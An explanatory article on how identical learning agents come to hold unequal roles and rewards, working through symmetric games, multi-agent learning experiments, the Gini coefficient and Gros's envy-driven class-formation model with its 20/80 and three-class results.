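# How identical learning agents end up with unequal roles and rewards

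## Identical agents and unequal outcomes: the basic ideas

A learning agent repeatedly chooses among options and adjusts its choices based on the results. It is usually a computer program, though in some experiments the agents are people. When several agents learn side by side, each one's results depend on what the others are doing, and this can lead agents that started out identical to behave differently. Game theorists, economists and machine-learning researchers have all found groups of identical agents settling into different roles. A role is a lasting pattern of behaviour that distinguishes an agent from others of the same design. Some agents commit to a single option while others keep using several, and their earnings may differ as well.

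Gros (2020), in *Self induced class stratification in competitive societies of agents*, asked whether a society of initially interchangeable agents could separate into classes. In the model, every agent has the same options, and the same formula determines everyone's payoffs. The agents differ only in their starting strategies, which Gros draws at random. The model is mainly about agents that compare their success with the average, but earnings spread out even without this comparison. No agent is cleverer or better placed than another, so where each one ends up depends on the random starting strategies.

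The agents are identical in that the same parameters apply to all of them. Gros calls such agents undifferentiated. They are still distinguishable, because each has its own strategy and can change it while the others keep theirs. Without this ability, they could not take on different roles.

### Strategies and equilibria

A game, in the technical sense, consists of a set of agents, the options open to each, and a payoff for every agent under every combination of choices. An agent with a pure strategy always picks the same option. An agent with a mixed strategy picks among several options with fixed probabilities, such as A five times in six and B the rest of the time. The payoff is what an agent gets from a single choice, so the average reward, which is the expected payoff over all of an agent's choices, is the better measure of how well it is doing.

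A game treats its agents alike if they have the same options and if swapping any two agents, along with their choices, just swaps their payoffs. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls such a game totally symmetric and traces the definition to von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1944.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The equilibrium is symmetric if all the agents use the same strategy. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many agents and options has an equilibrium that respects all the game's symmetries. A group of identical agents therefore always has at least one equilibrium in which all of them use the same strategy and have the same expected reward, so the lack of an equal equilibrium cannot explain unequal outcomes. The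 theorem does not establish whether learning agents will reach an equal equilibrium, or whether it would give them good rewards.

### A game that pays 10 and 6

Two agents each choose between options A and B. If they choose differently, the one that chose A gets 10 and the one that chose B gets 6. If both choose A, they get 4 each, and if both choose B, they get nothing. The table lists the first agent's payoff first.

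| | Second agent picks A | Second agent picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent picks A** | 4, 4 | 10, 6 |
| **First agent picks B** | 6, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the first agent always picks A and the second always picks B. The first agent's reward would drop from 10 to 0 if it switched, and the second's would drop from 6 to 4. Neither gains by switching alone, so this is a pure Nash equilibrium with unequal rewards. The same is true if the first agent always picks B and the second always picks A.

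For the symmetric equilibrium, let each agent pick A with probability *p*. An agent will mix only if A and B pay it equally well, since otherwise it would do better to stick to whichever pays more. Against a partner who picks A with probability *p*, the expected payoffs are:

- A: 4*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 6*p*
- B: 6*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 6*p*

These are equal when 12*p* = 10, so *p* = 5/6, and each agent expects 6 × 5/6 = 5.

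The equal outcome gives each agent 5, while the worse of the two unequal roles gives 6. The agent that always picks B gets less than its partner but more than it would under equality. The equal outcome gives less because the agents often pick the same action. When they each independently pick A with probability 5/6, on average both pick A in 25 rounds out of 36 and both pick B in one, which leaves only ten in which they split up and collect the full 16 between them. No common probability would give them 6 each. The best is 2/3, which gives each agent about 5.33, but it is not an equilibrium, because each agent would gain by picking A more often.

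Whether the worse role in an unequal equilibrium beats the symmetric equilibrium depends on the payoffs, so this result is not a general defence of inequality. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through two standard games with opposite rankings. In the battle of the sexes, two agents want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. An agent gets 2 for meeting at its own favourite, 1 for meeting at the other's, and nothing if they miss each other. The mixed equilibrium brings each agent 2/3, less than even the worse role. In chicken, each agent swerves or drives straight. Both get 6 if both swerve, a lone swerver gets 2 against the other's 7, and a crash leaves both with nothing. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent swerves with probability 2/3 and earns about 4.67 on average, while the worse role in the unequal equilibrium earns only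 2. An agent that always swerves while the other drives straight therefore has a real grievance. The agent on B in the 10/6 game has a weaker one, because it also benefits from the unequal outcome and can object only that the other agent benefits more.

The payoffs also don't determine which agent gets the 10, and if both hold out for A, they get 4 each. In a single round between strangers, the agents may be unable to reach the unequal equilibria at all. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars that all run the same software. In the same situation, the cars must all use the same strategy, so they can act differently only by chance.

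### How the symmetry breaks

Agents that play repeatedly can leave the symmetric equilibrium by learning from past results. Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, describe about the simplest form of learning by trial and reward. An agent keeps a running score for each option, adds each payoff to the score of the option that earned it, and picks each option with probability proportional to its score. It doesn't need to know anything about the other agents. Suppose two such learners are at the symmetric equilibrium of the 10/6 game, and chance leads one of them to pick A nine times in ten. For its partner, A now yields 4.6 on average and B yields 5.4. The partner shifts towards B, which makes A more rewarding for the first agent, and their choices grow further apart. This growth of small initial or random differences into lasting differences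 in behaviour is called symmetry breaking. It is why learners tend to leave the symmetric equilibrium even though neither could gain by moving away from it alone.

Something has to create the first small difference, though, and the agents must be able to maintain it. *HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) tested this with neural networks in a game where two agents share a reward of 1.0 if they act differently and 0.5 if they act alike. Two agents with separate networks averaged 0.88. When a single network controlled both agents, with no input to tell it which one it was controlling, they averaged 0.50, the same as a pair that always matched. (Two agents choosing by coin toss would average 0.75.) Adding the agent's number as an input raised the average to 0.64. The gap was much wider with sixteen agents, where separate networks scored 0.64 and the single network without agent numbers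 scored 0.06. Similarly, in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), removing the agents' identifiers made their policies fully symmetric, and the study attributes its main effects to small but persistent asymmetries between agents.

The payoffs also have to favour being different. Tessera and colleagues ran a companion game that rewarded identical actions, and there the single network scored a perfect 1.00 at every group size, while sixteen separate networks scored 0.07. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) shows that identical agents can keep acting alike even when a division of labour would earn slightly more. In its example, ten robots share a reward of 1 if all of them choose action *a*, and very slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and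 the other nine choose *c*. Any other combination earns nothing. Robots that all follow one strategy do best by choosing *a*, and that choice is stable even against small joint changes in which the robots change their strategies in different ways.

### Two meanings of "the same objective"

Writers on this subject often say that the agents have the same objective, which can mean two different things. In the 10/6 game, the agents have an identical payoff function, but each collects its own payoff, so one can do well while the other does badly. Under a shared team reward, all agents receive the same number, whoever did the work. The two are easy to confuse because "identical-interest game" is a standard name for a game with a shared reward. Garrido-Merchán also uses the term "common-payoff", which is harder to misread.

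The 10/6 game becomes a team game if both agents receive the sum of the two payoffs. They then get 16 each for splitting up, 8 for both choosing A and 0 for both choosing B. Splitting up is still an equilibrium, whichever agent takes A, and the agents still end up in different roles, but their nominal rewards are equal. The symmetric equilibrium also changes. Option A now brings 16 − 8*p* and option B brings 16*p*, which are equal at *p* = 2/3 instead of 5/6. Each agent chooses A less often because its reward now includes what its partner loses when they both choose it. In the original game, 2/3 was also the best probability for both agents to share. The two values match because, as Emmons and colleagues proved, any strategy in a symmetric team game that is locally the best for everyone to share is also a Nash equilibrium.

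In their own example, two identical taxis can serve two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they both drive to the same one. If each taxi chooses by tossing a coin, the team expects to earn 1.5. Neither taxi can improve on that alone, because every choice gives the same expected reward when the other taxi is tossing a coin. But if both change, so that one chooses the work group 60% of the time and the other chooses the home group 60% of the time, the expected reward rises to 1.52. It keeps rising as these preferences get stronger, up to the full 2. A team with a shared reward can therefore break symmetry without any competition.

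Both kinds of objective can apply to the same task. *Position* (Lee, Sathish and colleagues, 2026) describes a game with as many lanes as agents and room for one agent per lane. An agent alone in its lane scores 1, an agent that collides receives a fixed penalty, and the team reward is the sum of these individual scores. In the symmetric equilibrium, agents that cannot tell themselves apart choose lanes evenly at random, and each agent's chance of a collision rises from 50% with two agents towards 63% in large teams. Once the penalty exceeds about 0.58, a large team's expected reward is negative. Assigning one agent to each lane removes every collision, and since all lanes give the same score, no agent has reason to envy another's lane even if each keeps its own score.

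### Unequal roles, unequal access, unequal rewards

The lane game shows that unequal roles need not mean unequal rewards. Unequal access to a scarce resource is distinct from both and need not accompany either. In the market entry game that Duffy and Hopkins study, each agent either enters a market or stays out, and entrants earn less as more agents enter. Suppose there are ten agents and the market has a capacity of four. An agent that stays out earns 8. An entrant earns 8 plus 2 for every unfilled place, or minus 2 for every agent over capacity. If the same four agents always enter and the other six never do, access is very unequal, yet everyone earns 8. This is an equilibrium because an entrant would gain nothing by leaving and a fifth entrant would earn only 6. Three permanent entrants also form an equilibrium, but they earn 10 while the others earn 8. A measure of access alone would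 barely distinguish the two equilibria, even though only the second has unequal rewards.

Researchers often put a single figure on such gaps with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. Our World in Data's *What is the Gini coefficient* defines it as the expected gap between two people's incomes as a share of twice the mean income. Zero means perfect equality. The formula in MathWorld's *Gini Coefficient* runs over all *n*² ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself:

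G = (sum of |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| over all pairs) / (2 × *n*² × mean)

For rewards of 10 and 6, the four gaps are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which add up to 8. The mean is 8, so the denominator is 2 × 4 × 8 = 64 and the coefficient is 0.125. The definition in CORE Econ's *Unit 5 The rules of the game* averages only over pairs of different individuals, which gives 0.25 for the same rewards. The difference is only 1% in a group of a hundred, but many experiments with learning agents use fewer than ten, where a Gini coefficient is hard to interpret without its formula.

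The Gini coefficient can measure inequality in access as well as in rewards. By MathWorld's formula, the market with four permanent entrants has a Gini coefficient of 0.6 for entries and 0 for rewards. With three entrants, the coefficients are 0.7 and about 0.05.

Two weaknesses of the coefficient matter when comparing learning agents. First, it ignores the total payoff. In the symmetric equilibrium of the 10/6 game, both agents get 5 and the coefficient is 0, but each would be better off in either role of the unequal outcome, where the coefficient is 0.125. (If the two swapped roles every round, they would average 8 each and the coefficient would also be 0.) Second, it depends on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 100 to every payoff doesn't change how the game should be played, but it cuts the coefficient for the 10/6 split from 0.125 to below 0.01. Where payoffs can be negative, as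 in the lane game, the mean may be zero or below, which makes the coefficient meaningless.

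## Agents that compare rewards: one payoff function, two classes

In the 10/6 game, crowding alone gives identical agents unequal rewards. Gros also makes each agent's payoff depend partly on how its reward compares with the average. In simulations, this comparison splits the agents into two classes, each with a single reward level.

Gros calls this the "shopping trouble" model, after a story about friends who each buy a bottle for a wine tasting. Every shop specialises in one quality of wine and stocks a single bottle of each vintage. If two friends go to the same shop, one of them gets the second-best vintage. At the tasting they see what the others brought, and anyone who got a worse deal becomes envious.

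### The payoff formula

There are *M* agents and *N* options. An agent's strategy is a list of probabilities, with *p*ᵢ the probability of choosing option *i*. The payoff from that option is:

payoff of option *i* = *v*ᵢ − κ*C*ᵢ + ε*p*ᵢ log(*R* / R_mean)

The first term, *v*ᵢ, is the option's value, which is the same for everyone. Gros spaces the options evenly along a quality scale *q* from 0 to 2 and sets each option's value to 1 − (1 − *q*)². The value is therefore 1 for the middle option and falls to 0 at both ends. In the story, the value is the pleasure of the wine minus its price, so the most expensive bottle is no better a deal than the cheapest.

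The second term is the penalty for crowding. *C*ᵢ is the sum of the probabilities with which all the other agents choose option *i*, and κ (kappa) sets the size of the penalty. Two agents that always choose the same option each lose κ, and three each lose 2κ. An agent that chooses the option a fifth of the time reduces the reward of an agent that always chooses it by 0.2κ on average.

The third term is envy, with strength ε (epsilon). *R* is the agent's own average reward, R_mean is the average over all agents, and the logarithm is natural. The term is negative for an agent below the mean and positive for one above it, so it covers both ordinary envy and satisfaction at being ahead. Gros chose a logarithm because people tend to perceive quantities such as brightness, number and duration on a roughly logarithmic scale.

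The factor *p*ᵢ in the envy term makes the effect of envy depend on how widely an agent spreads its choices. Suppose ε is 0.8 and an agent earns half the mean reward. The logarithm of one half is about −0.69, so envy lowers the agent's payoff by 0.55 per choice if it always picks the same option, but by only 0.055 if it spreads its choices evenly over ten options. For an agent that earns twice the mean, the term instead raises the payoff by the same amounts. The envy term therefore favours mixed strategies for low earners and pure strategies for high earners.

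The term also creates a feedback loop, because an agent's reward depends on how that reward compares with the mean of all agents' rewards. A small disadvantage lowers the agent's reward, which makes the comparison worse and lowers the reward again.

An agent works out its payoffs from its own strategy, the total crowd at each option and the mean reward. It does not need to know what any other agent is doing, and the model gives it no way to copy another agent's strategy.

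### How the agents learn

Gros's agents learn by replicator dynamics, an updating rule that raises the probability of options paying above the agent's current average and lowers the rest. At each step, the agent multiplies each probability by that option's payoff and divides by its average reward, so that the probabilities still add up to 1. Gros usually adds 20 to all payoffs first, which gives:

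new *p*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ × (payoff of option *i* + 20) / (*R* + 20)

Suppose an agent splits its choices evenly between two options that pay 0.8 and 0.6. In one step, the probability of choosing the better option rises from 50% to 50.24%; without the added constant, it would rise to 57%. The constant keeps the steps small and prevents negative numbers from disrupting the calculation, without changing which options beat the average. Gros typically ran half a million steps.

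The learners in Duffy and Hopkins's market game try one option at a time and learn from the payoff they happen to get. Gros's agents instead update on the expected payoffs of all their options at once. The two kinds of learning are related. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) credits Börgers and Sarin with showing that a simple trial-and-reward rule called cross-learning becomes equivalent to replicator dynamics in the continuous-time limit. Because Gros's agents learn from expected payoffs, the only randomness in the simulation is each agent's starting strategy.

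### Without envy

When ε is 0, each agent only weighs a good option that another agent already occupies against a worse one that is free. Gros ran this case with 100 agents, 100 options and κ at 0.3. Every agent ended up with a pure strategy. They occupied 65 options, with two agents on each of the 35 most valuable and one on each of the next 30.

Gros calls this "forced cooperation". The agents avoid one another as far as they can, as if they had agreed to divide up the options, but each does so only because crowding lowers its own payoff.

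With these numbers, the payoff formula gives rewards spread continuously from about 0.58 to about 0.87. The highest earners are alone on options worth about 0.87, while the two agents sharing the best option, worth 1, get 0.7 each. Other agents don't join the highest earners because a second agent on one of those options would get 0.57, slightly less than the lowest reward anyone already has.

Gros describes this equilibrium as unique, which can't be true of equilibria in general. Nash's theorem guarantees another one in which all the agents use the same strategy. Gros's own formula for the reward in that case, which is accurate for large numbers of options, is:

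shared reward = 1 − (3κ(*M* − 1) / 2*N*)^(2/3)

With 100 agents, 100 options and κ = 0.3, this comes to 0.42. As in the 10/6 game, everyone does better in the unequal outcome, where even the worst-off agent gets 0.58.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect learning to settle down without envy, because the model is then a congestion game, in which the payoff from an option depends only on how many agents choose it. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, proved that an update of the same form as Gros's converges to a Nash equilibrium in every congestion game, provided that each agent starts with some probability on every option and the multipliers stay positive under any possible crowding. With 100 agents, guaranteeing positive multipliers would take a constant of almost 30. Gros used 20, so the theorem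 doesn't strictly cover that run, but agents with random starting strategies begin far less crowded than in the worst case.

The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach, so the evidence that they end up with pure strategies comes from the simulation. The theorem also stops applying when the formula includes envy, because an option's payoff then depends on the agent's own probabilities and the mean reward as well as on the crowd.

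### When the poorer of two agents starts to mix

In *Collective Strategy Condensation*, Gros (2021) uses two agents and two options to show how envy changes a pure strategy into a mixed one. Suppose option *a* is worth 1, option *b* is worth 0.8 and κ is again 0.3. The first agent always picks *a* and the second always picks *b*. Without envy, neither would gain by switching. The second agent would get 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 by joining the first at *a*, less than its current 0.8.

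The mean reward is 0.9, so envy makes *b* less attractive to the second agent:

- staying at *b*: 0.8 + ε log(0.8 / 0.9) = 0.8 − 0.118ε
- trying *a*: 1 − 0.3 = 0.7

The envy term for *a* is zero because it is proportional to the probability of choosing the option, and the second agent never chooses *a*. The two payoffs are equal when ε = 0.1 / 0.118, about 0.85. Above that level, the second agent sometimes chooses *a*, even though neither option has changed in value and the first agent has not changed its behavior.

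This calculation uses the rewards the agents would have without envy, 1 and 0.8. In the full model, the rewards that agents compare already include envy. The second agent's envy lowers its reward below 0.8, the first agent's satisfaction raises its own above 1, and the wider gap strengthens the second agent's envy. This feedback lowers the threshold to about 0.42, half the simpler estimate. Gros later came to regard comparing such rewards as unrealistic, because it requires agents to know how satisfied the others feel. In *Collective strategy condensation towards class-separated societies* (Gros, 2022), agents compare material incomes instead, and three classes form rather than two.

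Past the threshold, the second agent shifts only partly from *b* to *a*. As it picks *b* less often, the envy penalty on *b* shrinks and a penalty on *a* grows. It stops shifting when both options give it the same payoff. At an ε of 0.6, with the feedback included, this happens when it picks *a* about 18% of the time. The first agent then has to share *a* that often, but it still has no better option.

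### A hundred agents at two levels of envy

With many agents, the low earners' mixed strategies start to interfere with one another. Gros ran the model for several strengths of envy, with *M* = *N* = 100 and κ = 0.3.

At an ε of 0.4, the outcome still looks much like the one without envy. Ninety agents play pure strategies, 34 of them alone on their options and 56 in pairs. The other ten each play a different mixed strategy. Mixed strategies first appear at the edges of the range of options that the pure players occupy. Rewards still vary continuously, so there is no obvious line between rich and poor.

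At an ε of 0.8, the agents split into two classes. Twenty of them, the upper class, play pure strategies and all earn the same reward. The other 80, the lower class, all play the same mixed strategy, with identical probabilities, and all earn the same lower reward. Smaller groups split in the same way. With 20 agents and an ε of 0.7, seven joined the upper class and 13 the lower. With ten agents and an ε of 0.8, two joined the upper class and eight the lower. In a narrow range of ε between the two regimes, a run can end either way.

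The two-agent case already shows why poor agents mix. It is much more surprising that 80 agents with different starting points and no means of copying each other arrive at the same strategy. Gros argues that low earners keep looking for something better and spread their choices over more and more options, until there is no room left for separate mixed strategies and these merge into one.

Rearranging the payoff formula shows when such a merger can last. Let *S*ᵢ be the total crowd at option *i*, including the agent itself. Then:

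payoff of option *i* = (*v*ᵢ − κ*S*ᵢ) + *p*ᵢ × (κ + ε log(*R* / R_mean))

The first bracket is the same for all agents, so any difference between them comes from the second. Suppose two agents have almost the same strategy, but one picks option *i* slightly more often. If the second bracket is positive, that agent gains more from the option than the other, because an agent doesn't crowd itself. It then picks the option even more often, and the difference between the strategies grows. If the bracket is negative, the added envy from the extra visits outweighs the reduction in crowding, and the strategies become more similar.

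Without envy, the bracket is κ, which is always positive, so every agent ends up with its own pure strategy or shares an option with one other agent. With envy, the bracket is negative for any agent whose reward is below R_mean × exp(−κ/ε). This threshold is 47% of the mean reward at ε = 0.4 and 69% at ε = 0.8, so at the higher ε, agents with rewards closer to the mean are also drawn into the common strategy.

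### Deriving the two rewards

Gros derives exact-looking formulas for both rewards, starting with the lower class. Let R_L be its reward and *M*_L the number of agents in it, each of which picks a given option with probability *p*_L. The lower class mixes over many options, and all of them must pay the same, since otherwise its members would shift towards the better ones. On an option that no upper-class agent occupies, a lower-class agent faces *M*_L − 1 others of its own class, so:

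R_L = *v* − κ(*M*_L − 1)*p*_L + ε*p*_L log(R_L / R_mean)

Next, Gros considers what an upper-class agent would get from a first visit to the same option. It would face all *M*_L lower-class agents, but it would have no envy term there because it never normally picks the option. Gros sets this payoff equal to R_L as well:

R_L = *v* − κ*M*_L*p*_L

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves κ*p*_L + ε*p*_L log(R_L / R_mean) = 0. Dividing by *p*_L gives:

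R_L = R_mean × exp(−κ/ε)

This is the same dividing line as before. The number of agents, the number of options and the option values have all disappeared.

The second equation is the weak step. Gros takes it from the principle in evolutionary game theory that an agent facing an evolutionarily stable strategy gets the same payoff from every option the strategy uses. But the final equilibrium doesn't require this of an upper-class agent. Such an agent never picks the option, so the payoff there only has to be no higher than what the agent already gets. Gros acknowledges small deviations in the simulations and explains that the update multiplies each payoff by the probability of choosing the option, so learning can enforce the condition only while agents that will join the upper class still occasionally choose it.

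The next step magnifies small deviations because it divides by *p*_L, which is itself small. If *p*_L is 0.02 and ε is 0.8, a mismatch of 0.001 in the payoff changes the ratio of R_L to R_mean by about 6%. The derivation alone therefore doesn't establish the relation very firmly. Gros also checked the relation directly in the simulations and found that it held, which is better evidence.

The dividing line also suggests why this relation should hold. If the lower class earned more than R_mean × exp(−κ/ε), small differences between its members would grow, and some would leave for options of their own. Each departure adds a high earner and raises the mean relative to what the remaining members get. The departures should stop at about the point where the lower class's reward falls to the line. The relation is therefore plausible as an approximation, but it need not be exact because the number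 of agents must be whole.

### Why all upper-class agents earn the same

Upper-class agents hold options with different values, yet they earn equal rewards because of how lower-class agents distribute themselves around them.

On an option that one upper-class agent occupies, a lower-class agent pays an extra κ. The option must still pay it R_L, like every other option it uses. After the envy term cancels against part of the crowding term, as it did above, this condition becomes:

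R_L = *v* − κ*M*_L*p*_L − κ

In other words, *v* − κ*M*_L*p*_L = R_L + κ. The left-hand side is exactly what the option is worth to its upper-class occupant once the lower-class visitors have taken their toll, and it comes to R_L + κ whatever the original value was. The occupant always picks this option, so its envy term is ε log(R_U / R_mean), where R_U is its reward. Therefore:

R_U = R_L + κ + ε log(R_U / R_mean)

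This equation contains neither the option nor its value, so it is the same for every upper-class agent with an option to itself. One of its two solutions is R_L, as substituting the earlier relation confirms. The other is the larger reward that the upper class gets.

The equations also show how the lower class evens out rewards within the upper class. On any option the lower class uses, the average number of agents, including any upper-class occupant, is (*v* − R_L) / κ. In the simulation with 20 upper-class agents, R_L is about 0.42, so an option worth 1 attracts about 1.94 agents on average. If it has an upper-class occupant, lower-class visits make up the other 0.94 and reduce that occupant's reward by 0.28. An option worth 0.8 attracts only about 1.28 agents, so an upper-class occupant there gets 0.28 lower-class visits and loses only 0.08. Both occupants are left with about 0.72.

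The lower class leaves room for exactly one agent at each option where an upper-class agent has settled. An upper-class agent that moved to an option without one would find no such room, because the lower class already fills that option to the same level. Good options can therefore remain without an upper-class agent. Roughly half of the 100 options are valuable enough to support one, and the reward doesn't depend on which of these the 20 upper-class agents hold. In the simulations they cluster around the most valuable options, but Gros attributes this to the learning process, in which strategies that favour valuable options grow faster early on.

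The option values still affect the rewards indirectly, because they help determine how many agents end up in each class. Once that number is known, the rewards follow from κ and ε alone. Gros tested this by replacing the curved value function with a triangular one, and the same formulas held.

### The numbers for the 20/80 split

Only the mean reward is still missing. Let *f*_L and *f*_U be the fractions of agents in the lower and upper class. The mean is then *f*_U R_U + *f*_L R_L. Substituting the relation for R_L and solving for the upper-class reward gives:

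R_U = R_mean × (1 − *f*_L exp(−κ/ε)) / *f*_U

Putting both rewards into the equation for the upper class then leaves R_mean as the only unknown:

R_mean = ε*f*_U / (1 − exp(−κ/ε)) × log((exp(κ/ε) − *f*_L) / *f*_U)

For κ = 0.3, ε = 0.8 and a lower class of 80%, the calculation runs as follows:

- κ/ε = 0.375, so exp(−κ/ε) = 0.687 and exp(κ/ε) = 1.455
- the logarithm is log((1.455 − 0.8) / 0.2) = log(3.275) = 1.186
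- R_mean = 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.313 × 1.186 = 0.607
- R_L = 0.607 × 0.687 = 0.42
- R_U = 0.607 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.687) / 0.2 = 1.37

Gros reports that these formulas match the simulated rewards. But the formulas take the fraction of agents in the lower class from the simulation, so the match tests only the reward levels, not the class sizes. The formulas also assume that no two upper-class agents share an option, which Gros found was true in most runs.

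The upper-class reward is more than three times the lower, and splitting each reward into its parts shows where the difference comes from.

| | Upper class | Lower class |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents** | 20 | 80 |
| **Strategy** | one option each | the same mixture for all |
| **Option value minus crowding** | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| **Envy term** | +0.65 | between −0.01 and 0 |
| **Average reward** | 1.37 | 0.42 |

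The material gap between the classes is about 0.3, the same as κ. An upper-class agent is better off by roughly the amount that one agent's crowding would take away, because the others have made room for it. The rest of the total gap is the satisfaction of being ahead. Envy has almost no direct effect on the lower class's rewards, since its members spread their choices so widely, but this spreading keeps them crowding one another.

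The Gini coefficient also rises, from about 0.05 for the outcome without envy to 0.25 for the two-class rewards. If only the material part of the rewards counts, the two-class figure is about 0.10. The rise in inequality is therefore fivefold if the satisfaction of being ahead counts as something an agent receives, and twofold otherwise. Material incomes fall for everyone when the classes form, including those at the top.

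### Why equality doesn't last

The random starting strategies alone determine which 20 agents join the upper class. If all 100 started with exactly the same strategy, they would get the same payoffs, make the same updates and never separate.

Such equality would be fragile, though. Gros started simulations with all the agents close to a shared mixed strategy, with only 1% random noise, and they never stayed there. In the 2021 paper, Gros repeated the test with ε as high as 20, and every run ended with one or two agents in an upper class and the rest below them.

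The rearranged payoff formula shows why even extreme envy can't keep all the agents on the same strategy. When everyone earns the same, each agent's reward equals the mean, so the logarithm is zero and the envy term vanishes. That leaves only crowding, which drives similar strategies apart. A group of agents can keep a common strategy only if its members earn sufficiently less than the mean, which requires at least one other agent to earn more than the mean.

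## How far the two-class result holds

Gros found the 20/80 split using one level of envy and one version of the payoff formula. Changing either alters the number of classes, their sizes and sometimes whether they form.

### From many roles to one ruler

Gros ran the model with κ at 0.3 and 100 agents choosing among 100 options, using at least ten random starts at each level of envy (ε). The number of different mixed strategies rises until ε reaches about 0.6, as more low earners begin to mix, then falls to one at about 0.75. Between these two values, the same parameters can produce either two classes or a continuous spread of rewards. In twenty runs at an ε of 0.65, about half ended each way. In this range, the random starting strategies therefore determine whether classes form at all, as well as which agents belong to each.

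The upper class keeps shrinking as envy grows. Above an ε of about 2.2, it usually has one member and occasionally two, a state Gros calls "monarchy". It never disappears, because a population with identical strategies is unstable at every level of envy that Gros tried.

Gros also gives an approximate formula for the size of the upper class, assuming that the lower class gets the reward everyone would get if all 100 agents shared one strategy, about 0.42. This is a good assumption because, in both cases, the common strategy spreads agents out until every option it uses gives the same reward, and the numbers of agents at these options must add up to about 100. The formula gives an upper class of 20 agents at ε = 0.8, as in the simulation, and one agent at ε = 2.2.

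When ε is 2.2, the reward formulas give a single ruler about 6.5 and everyone else 0.41. Only about 0.7 of the ruler's reward comes from the option itself. The rest is satisfaction at being ahead, which grows without limit as ε rises.

### What envy costs

To separate the material part from the psychological part, Gros defines an agent's income as its average reward minus the envy term:

income = *R* − ε log(*R* / R_mean) × (sum of squared probabilities)

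The sum of squared probabilities is 1 for a pure strategy and 1/*n* for an even spread over *n* options. In the 20/80 case, the upper class has an income of 1.37 − 0.65 = 0.72, and the lower class has about 0.42, since its envy term is close to zero. The table compares these incomes with those in the run without envy and under a single shared strategy.

| Income | No envy | Two classes, ε = 0.8 | One shared strategy |
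|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest** | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| **Mean** | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| **Lowest** | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Envy lowers the highest, mean and lowest incomes. Once the classes have formed, more envy hardly changes the income of either class, but the mean income keeps falling because fewer agents are in the upper class.

In the slides for the talk *Envy-induced collective strategy condensation*, Gros sums up the effect of envy on incomes as "everybody loses". That is true of the income levels but not of every agent. In the run without envy, roughly 80 of the 100 agents earn less than 0.72, the upper-class income with envy, so any of them that joined the upper class would gain. For example, an agent sharing the best option would go from 0.70 to 0.72. The other agents' losses are much larger.

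The table also shows that the lower class would earn the same 0.42 if the upper class joined it, so the upper class doesn't make the lower class worse off than it would be under full equality. The lower class does earn less than it would without envy, when agents have separate roles and get in each other's way less.

Comparison with others can also lower agents' rewards without any crowding. *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (2025) models agents that decide what reward would satisfy them. Those that look only at better-off peers overestimate the average reward, and their own expected reward falls substantially. This supports the general idea that comparison can be harmful, but not Gros's account of how classes form.

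### Three groups instead of two

Gros's 2022 version changes both crowding and envy. Crowding now takes away a share of an option's value instead of a fixed amount:

income from option *i* = *v*ᵢ × (1 − *C*ᵢ / 2)

Two agents that always pick the same option each get half its value, and a third agent would get nothing. Option values run from 1 to 4. The envy term compares incomes instead of rewards.

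At an ε of 1, 50 of the 100 agents each have an option to themselves, 42 share 21 options in pairs, and eight play different mixed strategies. At an ε of 4, Gros finds three groups:

- **Upper class:** 15 agents, each the only permanent occupant of an option, though lower-class agents may visit.
- **Middle class:** 46 agents sharing the 23 most valuable options in pairs.
- **Lower class:** 39 agents, all playing the same mixed strategy over 62 options.

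The paper's figure captions give 23 for the middle group, which is its number of strategies. If 23 were the number of agents, the groups would total only 77 agents. The legend in Gros's slides lists both counts, 23 strategies and 46 agents.

The middle class has the best options but earns less than the upper class because its members share them. Half of an option's value is between about 1.45 and 2, so middle-class incomes vary and fall on both sides of the mean. The earlier result that everyone in a class earns the same doesn't hold here. The number of classes also depends on whether we measure income or reward. There is a clear gap in income between the lower and middle classes but almost none in reward, because the poorest middle-class agents stick to one option and envy has its full effect on their reward.

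The shared mixed strategy carries over, with some qualifications. In runs with 200 agents, an average of 2.9 mixed strategies remained at an ε of 4, though they brought very similar incomes. The average fell to 1.0 only at an ε of 6. Gros also tried a different crowding rule, in which agents who choose the same option split its value equally, and found only quantitative differences.

When agents differ in how envious they are, whether an agent ends up poor no longer depends only on its starting strategy. Gros drew each agent's envy level ε at random between 0 and 8 in a population of 400. The lower class had 171 members, all with incomes between 1.058 and 1.067, compared with a population mean of 1.525. These agents had substantial levels of envy, while agents with little envy were somewhat more likely to earn close to the mean.

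The original model may explain why being less envious might help. In the 20/80 case, a lower-class agent that commits to one option earns at most about 0.43 at first, hardly more than before. Its income can rise to 0.72 only after the other lower-class agents have learned to avoid that option. An envious agent is likely to give up before then, because the envy penalty is largest for an agent that always makes the same choice.

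### How much the envy term builds in

Gros appears to have done all the follow-up work on the model, and there appears to have been no independent replication or published reply by late 2026. The envy term most needs checking, because it multiplies the comparison with the mean by *p*ᵢ, the probability of choosing the option. The average reward therefore contains the sum of squared probabilities, which builds in the tendency for high earners to play pure strategies and low earners to play mixed ones.

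Without the factor *p*ᵢ, envy would add the same amount to the payoff of every option. Replicator dynamics responds only to differences between options, so the extra amount would change the speed of learning but not its outcome. Every agent would end up behaving as it does without envy, however strongly it compared itself with others. The classes therefore require both comparison and the assumption that discontent makes an agent spread its choices.

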